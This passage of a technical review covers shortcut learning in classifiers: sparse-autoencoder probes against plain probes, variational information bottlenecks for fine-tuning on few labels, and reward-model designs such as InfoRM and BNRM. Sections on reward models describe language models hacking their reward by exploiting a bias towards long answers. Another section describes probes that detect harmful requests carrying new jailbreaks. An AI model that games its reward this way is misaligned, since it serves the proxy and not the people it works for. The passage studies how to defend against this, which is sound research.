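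To build a sparse probe, they calculated each feature's average value in the positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. The rival methods used the original activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on principal components
- a nearest-neighbour classifier
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
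- a small neural network

With so many methods and tasks, sparse probes were bound to score best on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding sparse probes to the five other methods improved results. For each task, they picked whichever of the five had the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with sparse probes included. The difference between the two test scores measures how much sparse probes add.

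With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the rule picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no great surprise, because overfitting is a smaller problem when labels are plentiful. The harder conditions were a better test of the idea:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** between 5 and 95 percent positive examples.
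- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.

Sparse probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of these three conditions. For wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression, because the flipped labels made the validation scores unreliable. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the rule broke these ties in favour of sparse probes. Sparse probes were therefore often selected, but they still didn't raise the average. The results for these three conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

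Average AUROC fell only very slightly as the dictionary grew from 16,000 features to a million. The number of features available to the probe mattered more. On almost every task, AUROC rose as this number increased from 1 to 512, so restricting the probe to fewer features reduced its performance even on ordinary test data.

### Living rooms in English and French

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on eight sets of shifted data. Three used translated text, three used altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder versions of standard language tests. Sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression on these sets.

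One possible reason was that the sparse probes used artefacts. To test this, the researchers took three tasks on which sparse probes transferred badly and selected eight features for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance, with instructions to put spurious ones last. If artefacts were the problem, removing the low-ranked features should have improved transfer.

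Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for recognizing the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. It did not help with the third task, recognizing politicians. The paper's main text gives an increase of 0.077 for that task, but this appears to be a mistake, since removing features failed there according to both the figure caption and the appendix.

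The table shows four of the eight "living room" features. The shifted data were French translations.

| What the feature responds to, according to its description | Relevance rank | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
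| Laboratory equipment and materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The technical-terms feature looks like an artefact, and removing it was sensible. But the best-ranked feature alone scored 0.99 on the English test data and only 0.64 in French. Across GPT-4o's translations of "living room" into 15 languages, this feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Removing the other seven features gained 0.024, which is only about 6 percent of the drop from English to French.

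The test may underestimate the role of artefacts, because o1 judged the features by their descriptions, which were sometimes wrong. The feature it ranked last had the highest French score of the eight. Still, the "living room" case suggests a different cause, which is that the rule captures too narrow a version of the concept. A rule that matches only the English phrase is a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition if the intended concept includes French living rooms, but it doesn't depend on an unrelated property such as punctuation.

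This seems to conflict with Anthropic's good results on translated prompts. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's classifier did not depend on a single English phrase, because it could combine many features from a dictionary trained largely on biology text.

### Punctuation in human and AI texts

One of the 113 tasks contained an artefact almost identical to the full stop in the film reviews. The task was to distinguish texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT-3.5. A single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

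The plain probe had learned something similar. The researchers ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of unrelated text, and its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. They could therefore have found the artefact without a sparse autoencoder. But they already knew what to look for from the sparse feature when they ran this check, so it doesn't show that the plain probe would have been equally convenient.

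Other tasks had similar problems. A feature for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78. Another feature, which apparently tracked text length, reached about 0.99 on three tasks that were supposed to be about news topics.

Sparse features also helped identify incorrect labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature activated on ungrammatical text, including sentences such as "He will can go" that CoLA labels as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. The plain probe revealed many of the same errors.

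On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only that one feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than a 128-feature probe, which did better than the plain probe. This is consistent with fewer adjustable weights making wrong labels harder to learn. But all three had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the one-feature classifier must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

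### Stronger baselines

Part of Anthropic's reported advantage may have come from a weak baseline. Taking each feature's highest value across a text is reasonable because a feature is meant to represent a concept that may appear anywhere in it. The individual numbers in a raw activation have no such meaning, so taking their highest values makes less sense, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly.

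They repeated the comparison on a random subset of their tasks. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, sparse probes beat plain ones 2.2 percent of the time. That share rose to 19.6 percent when only the sparse probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7 percent when the plain probes could use it too, through a learned weighting of its tokens. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the shares differ by at most eight tasks.

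Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another result favouring sparse features also came from comparing them with plain probes on the last token. They caution that this may not fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also differed in their models, data and feature selection methods. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues' results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post.

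### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of probe detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples based on HarmBench and Alpaca. The test data came from other collections and contained new *jailbreaks*, which are additions to a prompt meant to make a model comply with a harmful request.

The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single sparse feature could fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on further data of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

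The plain probe succeeded, whereas Wang and colleagues found failures in probes for harmful requests. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Smith and colleagues included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting its words, so texts with alarming words were not always labelled harmful. The test may also have been easier in one respect, because it included AdvBench, which closely resembles HarmBench.

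They had also used sparse features to remove artefacts from the training data. One of the best features for separating the two collections responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. Removing this artefact presumably helped the plain probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful sparse autoencoders can be for preparing a dataset.

Another experiment separates the effect of losing information from the effect of using only a few features. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which have the same width as the original activations. Their AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations on ordinary test data, and 0.048 lower on the new data. With the additional chat training, the gap on the new data was still 0.039. The reconstructions evidently left out information that hardly mattered in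 distribution but helped the probes generalize.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the sparse probes' poor transfer. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may represent the right concepts badly or not at all. It may also represent artefacts just as well as concepts, in which case making a probe sparse would not favour the concepts. The punctuation and question-mark features fit this last explanation. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

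### Questions without an answer

Plain probes do not always transfer well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether probes can detect from a model's activations that a question is unanswerable. They trained probes on SQuAD, which pairs questions with passages that may or may not contain the answer. They then tested the probes on two other collections of passages, equations with an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a celebrity or an unknown person.

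On SQuAD, the best single features were about 80 percent accurate, compared with about 90 percent for the plain probe. The results on the other data varied widely:

- **Equations:** several features and the plain probe did well.
- **IDK, a collection similar to SQuAD:** a few features matched the plain probe.
- **BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions:** the features did badly.
- **Celebrities:** the plain probe did badly, while a few features did considerably better.

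These results come from a late layer of Gemma 2. In an earlier layer, the dictionary contained features that worked well for BoolQ, equations or celebrities, but training on SQuAD did not select them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. Yoo and Skapars had a similar problem with principal components for deception, since their search needed labels from the test data to find the most useful ones.

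Transfer was often much worse when Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead. All of BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from a similar example, which is only one way a question can be unanswerable.

### Can better dictionaries help?

Nobody knows the true features in a language model's activations, so some researchers have tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. In one test, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares the best autoencoder with plain probes trained to detect each true feature. On F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the autoencoder reached about 0.88 and the probes 0.974. However, the probes learned from two million activations,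 so this result is weak evidence about how they would compare with only a few hundred labels.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) investigated why sparse features fail on new data. Its artificial training data left out certain combinations of concepts. For example, concept 1 might always appear with concept 2, so a classifier could use concept 2 to detect concept 1. The test data would then pair concept 1 with concept 3 instead.

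With the true dictionary, a method that searches separately for the best sparse description of each activation gave about 97 percent accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the method had to learn the dictionary, it still beat a plain probe with up to 500 concepts, with 92 percent accuracy against 83 percent, but it fell behind with many more. Applying the same search to an autoencoder's dictionary helped little because many of the learned directions were wrong. A sparse representation can therefore protect against this kind of shortcut in principle, but only if its directions match the concepts.

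The advantage was much smaller on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 percent with the separate search, 95.6 percent with a plain probe and 94.6 percent with an autoencoder. All eight tests were in-distribution, because no public benchmark leaves out known combinations of concepts in ordinary text.

Changing the autoencoder's training can also improve transfer. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30 percent of the tokens in the autoencoder's training text with "...". This breaks up common word combinations, which might otherwise lead the autoencoder to learn overly narrow features. On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted test sets, average AUROC rose by 1.48 percent for the small model Pythia-160M and by 2.4 percent for Gemma-2-2B,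 but plain probes on the original activations still scored higher.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tried a new autoencoder design. They also tried discarding a third of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 directions before training the autoencoder, keeping those that most affect the model's output. On SAEBench, another set of tests for sparse autoencoders, the new design beat earlier ones when a probe could use only a few features. Discarding directions first helped slightly when the probe was limited to very few features, but not when it could use more. On the benchmark of 113 tasks, the gains were marginal.

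## Fine-tuning on few labels through an information bottleneck

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so their training does not favour the features a particular task needs. An *information bottleneck* is a layer that is trained together with the classifier and limits how much information the classifier receives about each input.

A pretrained representation is general, so it contains information that a particular task doesn't need. The 4,096 numbers that describe a film review also reflect its length, the film's genre and much else with no bearing on the reviewer's opinion. Two hundred labels are too few to identify the irrelevant parts, because some of those parts match the labels by chance. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) therefore adds a penalty for all the information that reaches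 the classifier, so that information is worth keeping only if it helps to predict the labels. The paper applies this penalty during fine-tuning, which also changes the network that produces the representation.

### A price on information

Call the representation of an input *X*, its label *Y* and the output of the bottleneck *Z*. The classifier sees only *Z*. Training aims to minimize

β × I(*X*; *Z*) − I(*Z*; *Y*).

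Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term penalizes information in *Z* about the input, where β is the penalty per bit, and the second rewards information about the label. If favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, a *Z* that records only the label has a total of β − 1. If it also records which of eight equally common genres the film belongs to, it contains three more bits about the input, and the total rises to 4β − 1.

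Computing these quantities exactly is impractical for a large network, so the *variational* form replaces them with bounds. For each input, the bottleneck produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of *K* numbers. During training, the classifier receives random draws from the corresponding normal distributions, which amounts to adding noise to the means. The loss for an input *x* with label *y* is the average over these draws of

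β × KL[p(*z*|*x*), r(*z*)] − log q(*y*|*z*).

The last term is the usual classification loss, where q(*y*|*z*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on I(*Z*; *Y*). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution for this input, p(*z*|*x*), is from a reference distribution r(*z*) that is the same for all inputs. The average divergence over inputs is an upper bound on I(*X*; *Z*). If every input produced the reference distribution, *z* would contain no information about the input.

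Suppose the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number with mean μ and standard deviation σ then costs

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, costs nothing. A number whose mean is +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones costs 0.5 nats if σ is 1, but the noise then gives it the wrong sign 16 percent of the time. Reducing σ to 0.5 cuts this to 2 percent and raises the cost to 0.82 nats. Training therefore keeps the noise low only where precision improves the predictions enough. To classify new inputs, the finished model uses the means without noise.

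The width *K* limits information too. If signal and noise have the same variance, each number can carry at most half a bit, so 12 numbers carry at most 6 bits and 384 carry at most 192. Without noise, a narrow layer sets no strict limit in bits, because one exact number can encode any amount of information. It still gives the classifier fewer directions to use.

Suppose the only available feature is a yes-or-no one whose correlation with the label is ρ, with both answers and both labels equally common. The best *Z* then ignores it completely once β reaches ρ². Setting β to 0.1 therefore eliminates a feature with a correlation of 0.29, about the largest that chance produces among 4,096 numbers and 200 labels. But the full stop in the film reviews has a correlation of 1, so removing it requires a β of 1, which would also remove the reviewer's opinion. At lower values of β, a *Z* that records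 only the full stop and one that records only the opinion give the objective the same value, so it doesn't favour either. In some experiments, narrow bottlenecks have kept the shortcut, as the next section describes.

### Artefacts in inference datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested for shortcuts with natural language inference, the task of judging how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to a first (the premise). The two well-known datasets for this task are MultiNLI, with 393,000 training pairs, and SNLI, with 550,000. Their makers paid people to read a premise and write a hypothesis for each of the three labels. The writers' habits produced artefacts, such as the negation words in MultiNLI's contradictions.

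In 2018, several research groups exposed the problem by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so a classifier without it should do no better than guessing, which gives about 33 percent accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' hypothesis-only BERT model reached 62 percent on SNLI and 54 percent on MultiNLI.

Ordinary test sets contain the same artefacts as the training data, so researchers test for shortcuts on natural language inference datasets from other sources, where the artefacts differ. They also use "hard" subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI, which contain only the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

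### BERT with 200 to 6,000 examples

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues placed a bottleneck between BERT-base, which represents each text as 768 numbers, and its classifier. They tried 11 bottleneck widths from 12 to 384. The compression weight β started at 0.0001 or 0.00001 and grew by its starting value with each of up to 25 passes through the data, so it never exceeded 0.0025. Besides the two inference datasets, they used IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. The table gives test accuracy in percent, without and with the bottleneck, averaged over three runs.

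| Training examples | SNLI | MultiNLI | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58.7 → 61.4 | 49.9 → 53.6 | 79.0 → 83.1 | 41.6 → 42.3 |
| 500 | 68.1 → 70.8 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 83.7 → 84.5 | 44.1 → 46.7 |
| 1,000 | 74.7 → 75.8 | 65.2 → 66.4 | 84.8 → 85.0 | 46.8 → 48.0 |
| 3,000 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 70.7 → 71.9 | 86.2 → 86.3 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
| 6,000 | 80.9 → 81.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 | 87.0 → 87.2 | 51.9 → 51.3 |

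The gains are usually largest with 200 or 500 examples and shrink or vanish as the data grow, as expected if the bottleneck suppresses chance correlations, which also shrink with more data. With 200 SNLI examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, so a gain of 2.7 points from three runs is fairly uncertain, but the direction of the effect is the same on all four datasets.

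Someone with only 200 labels might gain less, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the bottleneck's width and the weight of its compression penalty using validation sets of 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples for these four tasks. They also chose from 22 combinations of settings for the bottleneck, compared with four for dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With 200 examples, dropout alone raised IMDB accuracy from 79.0 to 81.2 percent, about half the bottleneck's gain.

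In another experiment, they set β to zero, which removes any reason to add noise and leaves only a narrower layer. On three small datasets with 2,500 to 5,800 training examples, this version kept about half to four fifths of the full bottleneck's improvement. On RTE, another inference dataset, accuracy was 67.9 percent with plain BERT, 69.6 percent with the narrow layer and 70.5 percent with the full bottleneck. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't come from the penalty on information. That part may not all come from narrowness either, because the bottleneck also adds layers, and they didn't test those layers at the full width of 768.

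### Separating overfitting from shortcuts

None of these results show that the bottleneck reduces shortcut learning. On ordinary test data, a model that stopped using the artefacts would, if anything, lose accuracy, so the improvement has to come from less overfitting or better use of the features that predict the label in this distribution, including the artefacts.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expect fewer shortcuts because a bottleneck penalizes redundancy, so it may drop a feature that is useful alone but adds nothing to the others. They suppose that it takes many superficial features to match the performance of a few deep ones, in which case the deep features would incur a smaller penalty. This is plausible for inference datasets, where the artefacts are many weak habits of wording, but it doesn't apply to the film reviews, where a single bit predicts every label. The penalty weight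 is also very low, at most 0.0025. By the rule above, the bottleneck would remove a lone feature only if its correlation with the label was below 0.05, so stronger artefacts would disappear only if other features made them redundant.

This expectation was tested by running models trained on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI on 15 inference test sets. With either training set, the bottleneck improved accuracy on 13 of the 15, and the average gain was 5.5 points for SNLI and 3.8 for MultiNLI. A penalty on large weights gained only about 1 point on average in both cases. On ordinary test data at this training size, the bottleneck had gained just 0.4 and 1.1 points, so less overfitting probably can't explain the whole improvement.

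The 15 test sets include SNLI, MultiNLI and their hard subsets. Excluding those from the training dataset makes the average gains slightly larger, at 6.1 and 4.8 points. A more serious problem is that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same source. Yoo and Skapars' search for deception components had the same advantage. Plain BERT had no bottleneck width or information penalty to adjust, so some of the gain may come from fitting the bottleneck to each new dataset.

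Some of the largest gains may also reflect a change in how often the model gives each answer. SPR, one of the test sets, has only two labels, so "contradicts" and "does neither" both count as "does not follow". Plain BERT scored 50.2 percent on SPR after training on SNLI and 59.2 percent after training on MultiNLI, but with the bottleneck the scores were nearly the same, at 65.7 and 65.6 percent. Such similar scores could arise if both bottleneck models gave the more common answer to nearly every pair. A breakdown of the results by label would show whether they did.

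The hard subsets allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the same source as the full test sets but exclude pairs whose label a model can predict from the hypothesis alone. A model that relies less on artefacts should have a smaller gap in performance between the full test sets and the hard subsets.

| Training data | Test data | BERT: full set | BERT: hard subset | Bottleneck: full set | Bottleneck: hard subset |
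|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 80.5% | 65.7% | 81.8% | 68.4% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 61.8% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 72.7% | 59.7% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 64.3% | 57.0% | 67.9% | 60.3% |

For models trained on SNLI, the bottleneck narrowed the gap by 1.4 points on SNLI and 1.9 on MultiNLI. For models trained on MultiNLI, it widened the gap by about half a point or less. The bottleneck thus seems to have slightly reduced reliance on SNLI's artefacts but not on MultiNLI's. Most of its gain on the hard subsets also appears on the full sets.

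### Searching the compressed representation for artefacts

The bottleneck did much better on a different test. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze the trained models, fed them hypotheses without premises, and trained a new classifier to predict the label of the original pair from the representation. This classifier was 54 percent accurate on SNLI and 45 percent on MultiNLI with plain BERT, but only about 37 and 36 percent with the bottleneck, which is close to guessing.

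This suggests that the compressed representation contains little of the artefact, which is hard to reconcile with the small changes on the hard subsets. One possible explanation is that the frozen models had learned from pairs of sentences, so a hypothesis alone is an unusual input, and the bottleneck may encode the writer's habits only when a premise is present. The new classifier also learned from samples that included the bottleneck's noise, which could hide a weak signal. Alternatively, the hard subsets may contain pairs that are difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts, so even a model without shortcuts could have a large gap.

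The frozen-model test should also be repeated with labels for the hypothesis's topic, which is not an artefact. If the bottleneck had removed most information about the hypothesis, a classifier trained to recover the topic would fail too, so this comparison would show how selective the compression is.

### Reward models that prefer longer answers

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

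1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so the reward model can learn to reward length itself. The later training makes this shortcut worse than it would be in an ordinary classifier, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This is a form of *reward hacking*.

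Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a variational bottleneck between the language model that reads a response and the small network that scores it. They penalize the information the bottleneck keeps about the response beyond what it carries about the preference. This is the same trade-off as before, with β rescaled. The bottleneck worked best with 128 numbers and a β of 0.1, which is far higher than in the BERT study.

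To measure reward hacking, they replaced the human judges with a larger "gold" reward model, which labelled the comparisons used to train smaller ones. When a language model trained against a standard reward model, its scores from that model kept rising while its gold scores eventually fell. When the reward model had the bottleneck, both scores kept rising, even with a quarter of the preference labels wrong.

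In experiments with human preferences, language models trained with InfoRM gave considerably shorter responses on a dozen datasets than models trained with a standard reward model. GPT-4 also preferred the InfoRM responses, by 54.5 to 12.0 percent on one set of helpfulness prompts, with the rest tied. A bias towards long answers can't explain that preference. But the shorter responses don't prove that the bottleneck filtered out length specifically. Severe reward hacking can produce long, repetitive text for many reasons, and anything that reduced the hacking would shorten the responses.

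*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, reports in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy separately. For reward models built on four language models, the bottleneck raised accuracy on all four out-of-distribution benchmarks, by 2.0 points on average. In-distribution accuracy changed by less than half a point in seven of eight comparisons. This pattern is better evidence that the bottleneck reduces shortcut learning than the results with 200 examples, where in-distribution accuracy also improved. However, the gains were smallest, at 0.4 to 1.2 points, on RM-Bench, which is designed to include wrong answers that are longer and better formatted than the right ones.

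The bottleneck also did not eliminate reward hacking. On prompts designed to test harmlessness, response quality still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues noticed that the hacked responses lay far from the original model's responses in the bottleneck's representation, so they added a penalty on that distance, which made training more stable. The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's remaining shortcuts but does not remove them.

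Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because its objective doesn't target that bias. They penalize information in the reward model's representation about a specified attribute, such as which response is longer. A small network learns to predict the attribute from the representation, and the reward model learns to make that prediction fail. They report that this reduces biases towards length, formatting and flattery. Like the group weights used for Waterbirds, the method requires developers to know the artefact. It may also discard useful information, since a longer answer is sometimes better because of what it adds.

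### Lower correlation with length, little gain on hard pairs

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also avoid naming the bias. Their model, BNRM, describes each response with 1,024 noisy, non-negative numbers, multiplies each by a non-negative weight, and adds the results to get the score. A KL penalty keeps the numbers and weights close to a reference distribution, and the design encourages many of them to be near zero. This layer of numbers is eight times as wide as InfoRM's best one, so BNRM restricts the information and the form of the score more than the width.

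BNRM did especially well with little data. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a standard model trained on 20,000. With 40,000 comparisons, it scored 72.5 percent, compared with 71.2 for InfoRM and 64.5 for the standard model. Its score was almost the same, at 72.7 percent, with a KL penalty a tenth as strong. As in the BERT study, much of the benefit seems to come from the added layer rather than the penalty.

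In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style. In the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the worse response is longer and better formatted. On the hard pairs, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 with the standard model to 0.123 with BNRM. However, accuracy on the same benchmark suggests that this drop does not reflect a large reduction in shortcut use.

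| RM-Bench pairs | Standard reward model | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Normal | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| Hard | 33.6% | 36.3% |

BNRM still preferred the worse response in almost two thirds of the hard pairs, whereas guessing would do so in half. It improved most on the easy pairs, where style favours the better response, so the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs grew from 42.8 to 46.6 points. The correlation with length can fall without a matching gain in accuracy because it pools responses to many prompts, while accuracy depends on comparing two responses to the same prompt. A model could also rely less on length and still be misled by formatting.

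## Narrow bottlenecks that keep the shortcut, and bottlenecks of named concepts

If a bottleneck is too narrow to hold both the artefact and the intended concept, training may keep the artefact. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this in CelebA photographs. The task was to recognize blond hair, and the artefact was a small blue square that the researchers pasted onto 90 percent of the photographs of blond people and none of the others.

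They trained three networks, with hidden layers of 4, 32 and 128 numbers. For one test photograph, they drew heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to each network's prediction. The narrower the layer, the more the heatmap concentrated on the square. The wider networks also responded to other parts of the image.

They also trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the hidden layer of a trained classifier. The decoder reproduced the square sharply but turned different blond people with the square into nearly the same face, because the layer encoded little about them other than the square.

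The heatmaps are weak evidence for an effect of width, since they cover one photograph and one network per width. They also don't show how each network classifies a photograph when the square and the hair indicate different labels. Yang and colleagues tested this for an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 99.8 percent when every blond person had the square, 90.9 percent when nobody had it, and 4.5 percent when only the people who weren't blond had it.

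The 90.9 percent is weak evidence that the classifier had also learned to recognize hair colour, because a classifier that always answered "not blond" would score at least 86 percent. Blond people have no square in either of the last two tests, so the whole drop of 86 points must come from the other people, who therefore make up at least 86 percent of the photographs.

### Colour and shape in bits

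ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, is simple enough that we can calculate what a bottleneck should keep. Each digit is labelled as 0–4 or 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The digit's colour, red or green, matches its label 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the out-of-distribution test.

If the two labels are equally common and a yes-or-no feature matches the label with probability *p*, the feature carries

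1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits about the label. The table applies this to colour (*p* = 0.9) and to the digit's class as judged from its shape (*p* = 0.75). The last two columns show the accuracy of the best classifier for the training distribution.

| What the bottleneck records | Bits used | Bits about the label | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
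| Colour | 1 | 0.53 | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 1 | 0.19 | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 1.88 | 0.60 | 90% | 10% |

If the representation can hold only one bit, the best choice is to record colour. Recording shape as well takes another 0.88 bits but adds only 0.07 bits of information about the label, so with a penalty above about 0.08 per bit, recording colour alone scores better than recording both in full.

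A wider bottleneck doesn't improve the decision. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent of the training examples, while the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent. So when they disagree, colour is right three times out of four, and the best classifier always predicts from colour. Shape only changes how confident the classifier is. The ordinary classifier that Yang and colleagues trained came close to doing this, with 87.8 percent accuracy in distribution and 17.8 percent out of distribution.

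Compression thus favours the features that best predict the training labels. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) points out that this can remove a feature, such as shape here, whose link to the label is weak but the same everywhere. It argues for combining compression with a requirement that the link between features and label stay constant across several training environments, or datasets collected under different conditions.

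### Simple rules and the amount of data

Yang and colleagues explain shortcuts as the most efficient compression of the input that still predicts the labels. But in ColoredMNIST, colour and shape take one bit each, so a model relies on colour only because it predicts the label better. In the film reviews, the full stop and the opinion are tied (see the previous section).

The tie disappears if the complexity of the rule counts too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule with the smallest total of two costs: the bits needed to describe the rule, and the bits needed to encode the training labels with its help. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples. A more complex but more accurate rule therefore wins once the number of examples exceeds

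(extra bits to describe the rule) / (bits saved per label).

For example, suppose shape matched the label 95 percent of the time and colour 90 percent, and the shape rule took 500 more bits to describe. The shape rule would save 0.18 bits per label compared with the colour rule, so it would give the shorter total description after about 2,700 examples. In the actual ColoredMNIST data, colour is both simpler and more predictive, so more data of the same kind never favours shape. In the film reviews, the opinion rule saves no bits per label compared with the full-stop rule, so the full-stop rule gives the shorter description for any number of reviews.

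The same model predicts that too much data can hurt when the artefact is complex. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to a variant of ColoredMNIST, drawing them from a different bank of random patterns in each environment. A network must memorize these patterns to use the watermarks, which is worthwhile only with many examples. With fewer examples, a bias towards simple rules keeps the network from relying on the watermarks. They report that as the amount of data changed, real networks changed which features they used, much as the model predicted.

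Whether compression helps should therefore depend on how much information the shortcut requires. Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *BoRAD*, argue that compression alone doesn't remove a shortcut if the shortcut is the smallest summary of the input that keeps all the information about the label available in the training data. The full stop is such a summary, and the opinion is an equally small one. A tight bottleneck can also keep colour in ColoredMNIST, which nearly meets the condition because shape adds only 0.07 bits.

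The statement is a theoretical remark in a paper on a different problem, finding defects in manufactured goods. A network learns to reconstruct images of normal products, and any parts of an image it fails to reconstruct count as defects. The shortcut is to copy the whole input, including the defects. Copying requires a lot of information, so limiting capacity does help prevent it, but too tight a limit makes the network confuse one kind of product with another.

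### An optimum at the width of the input

A bottleneck can also be too narrow for the task. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict the next step of a time series. They took each series from a system with three variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, rotated it randomly into ten dimensions and added noise. The network had 500 fixed units, a trained bottleneck and a linear output layer. They tested it on new rotations and on three systems not used in training.

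The error on both tests fell as the bottleneck widened to ten numbers, the width of the input, and rose slightly beyond that. Each rotation places the three variables along different directions, so a layer narrower than the input probably loses part of the signal for some rotations, even if it has one number for each variable.

Without the bottleneck, the network fitted its training data but failed on both tests. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for generalization. But it was the only part they trained by backpropagation, so removing it took away most of the learning as well as the narrowness. A trained layer of 500 numbers would be a fairer comparison, and it might not do much worse, since error rose only slightly as the bottleneck widened beyond ten numbers. The data also contained no deliberate artefact, so the study measures generalization broadly rather than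 shortcut avoidance specifically.

### Trapping the shortcut in a few numbers

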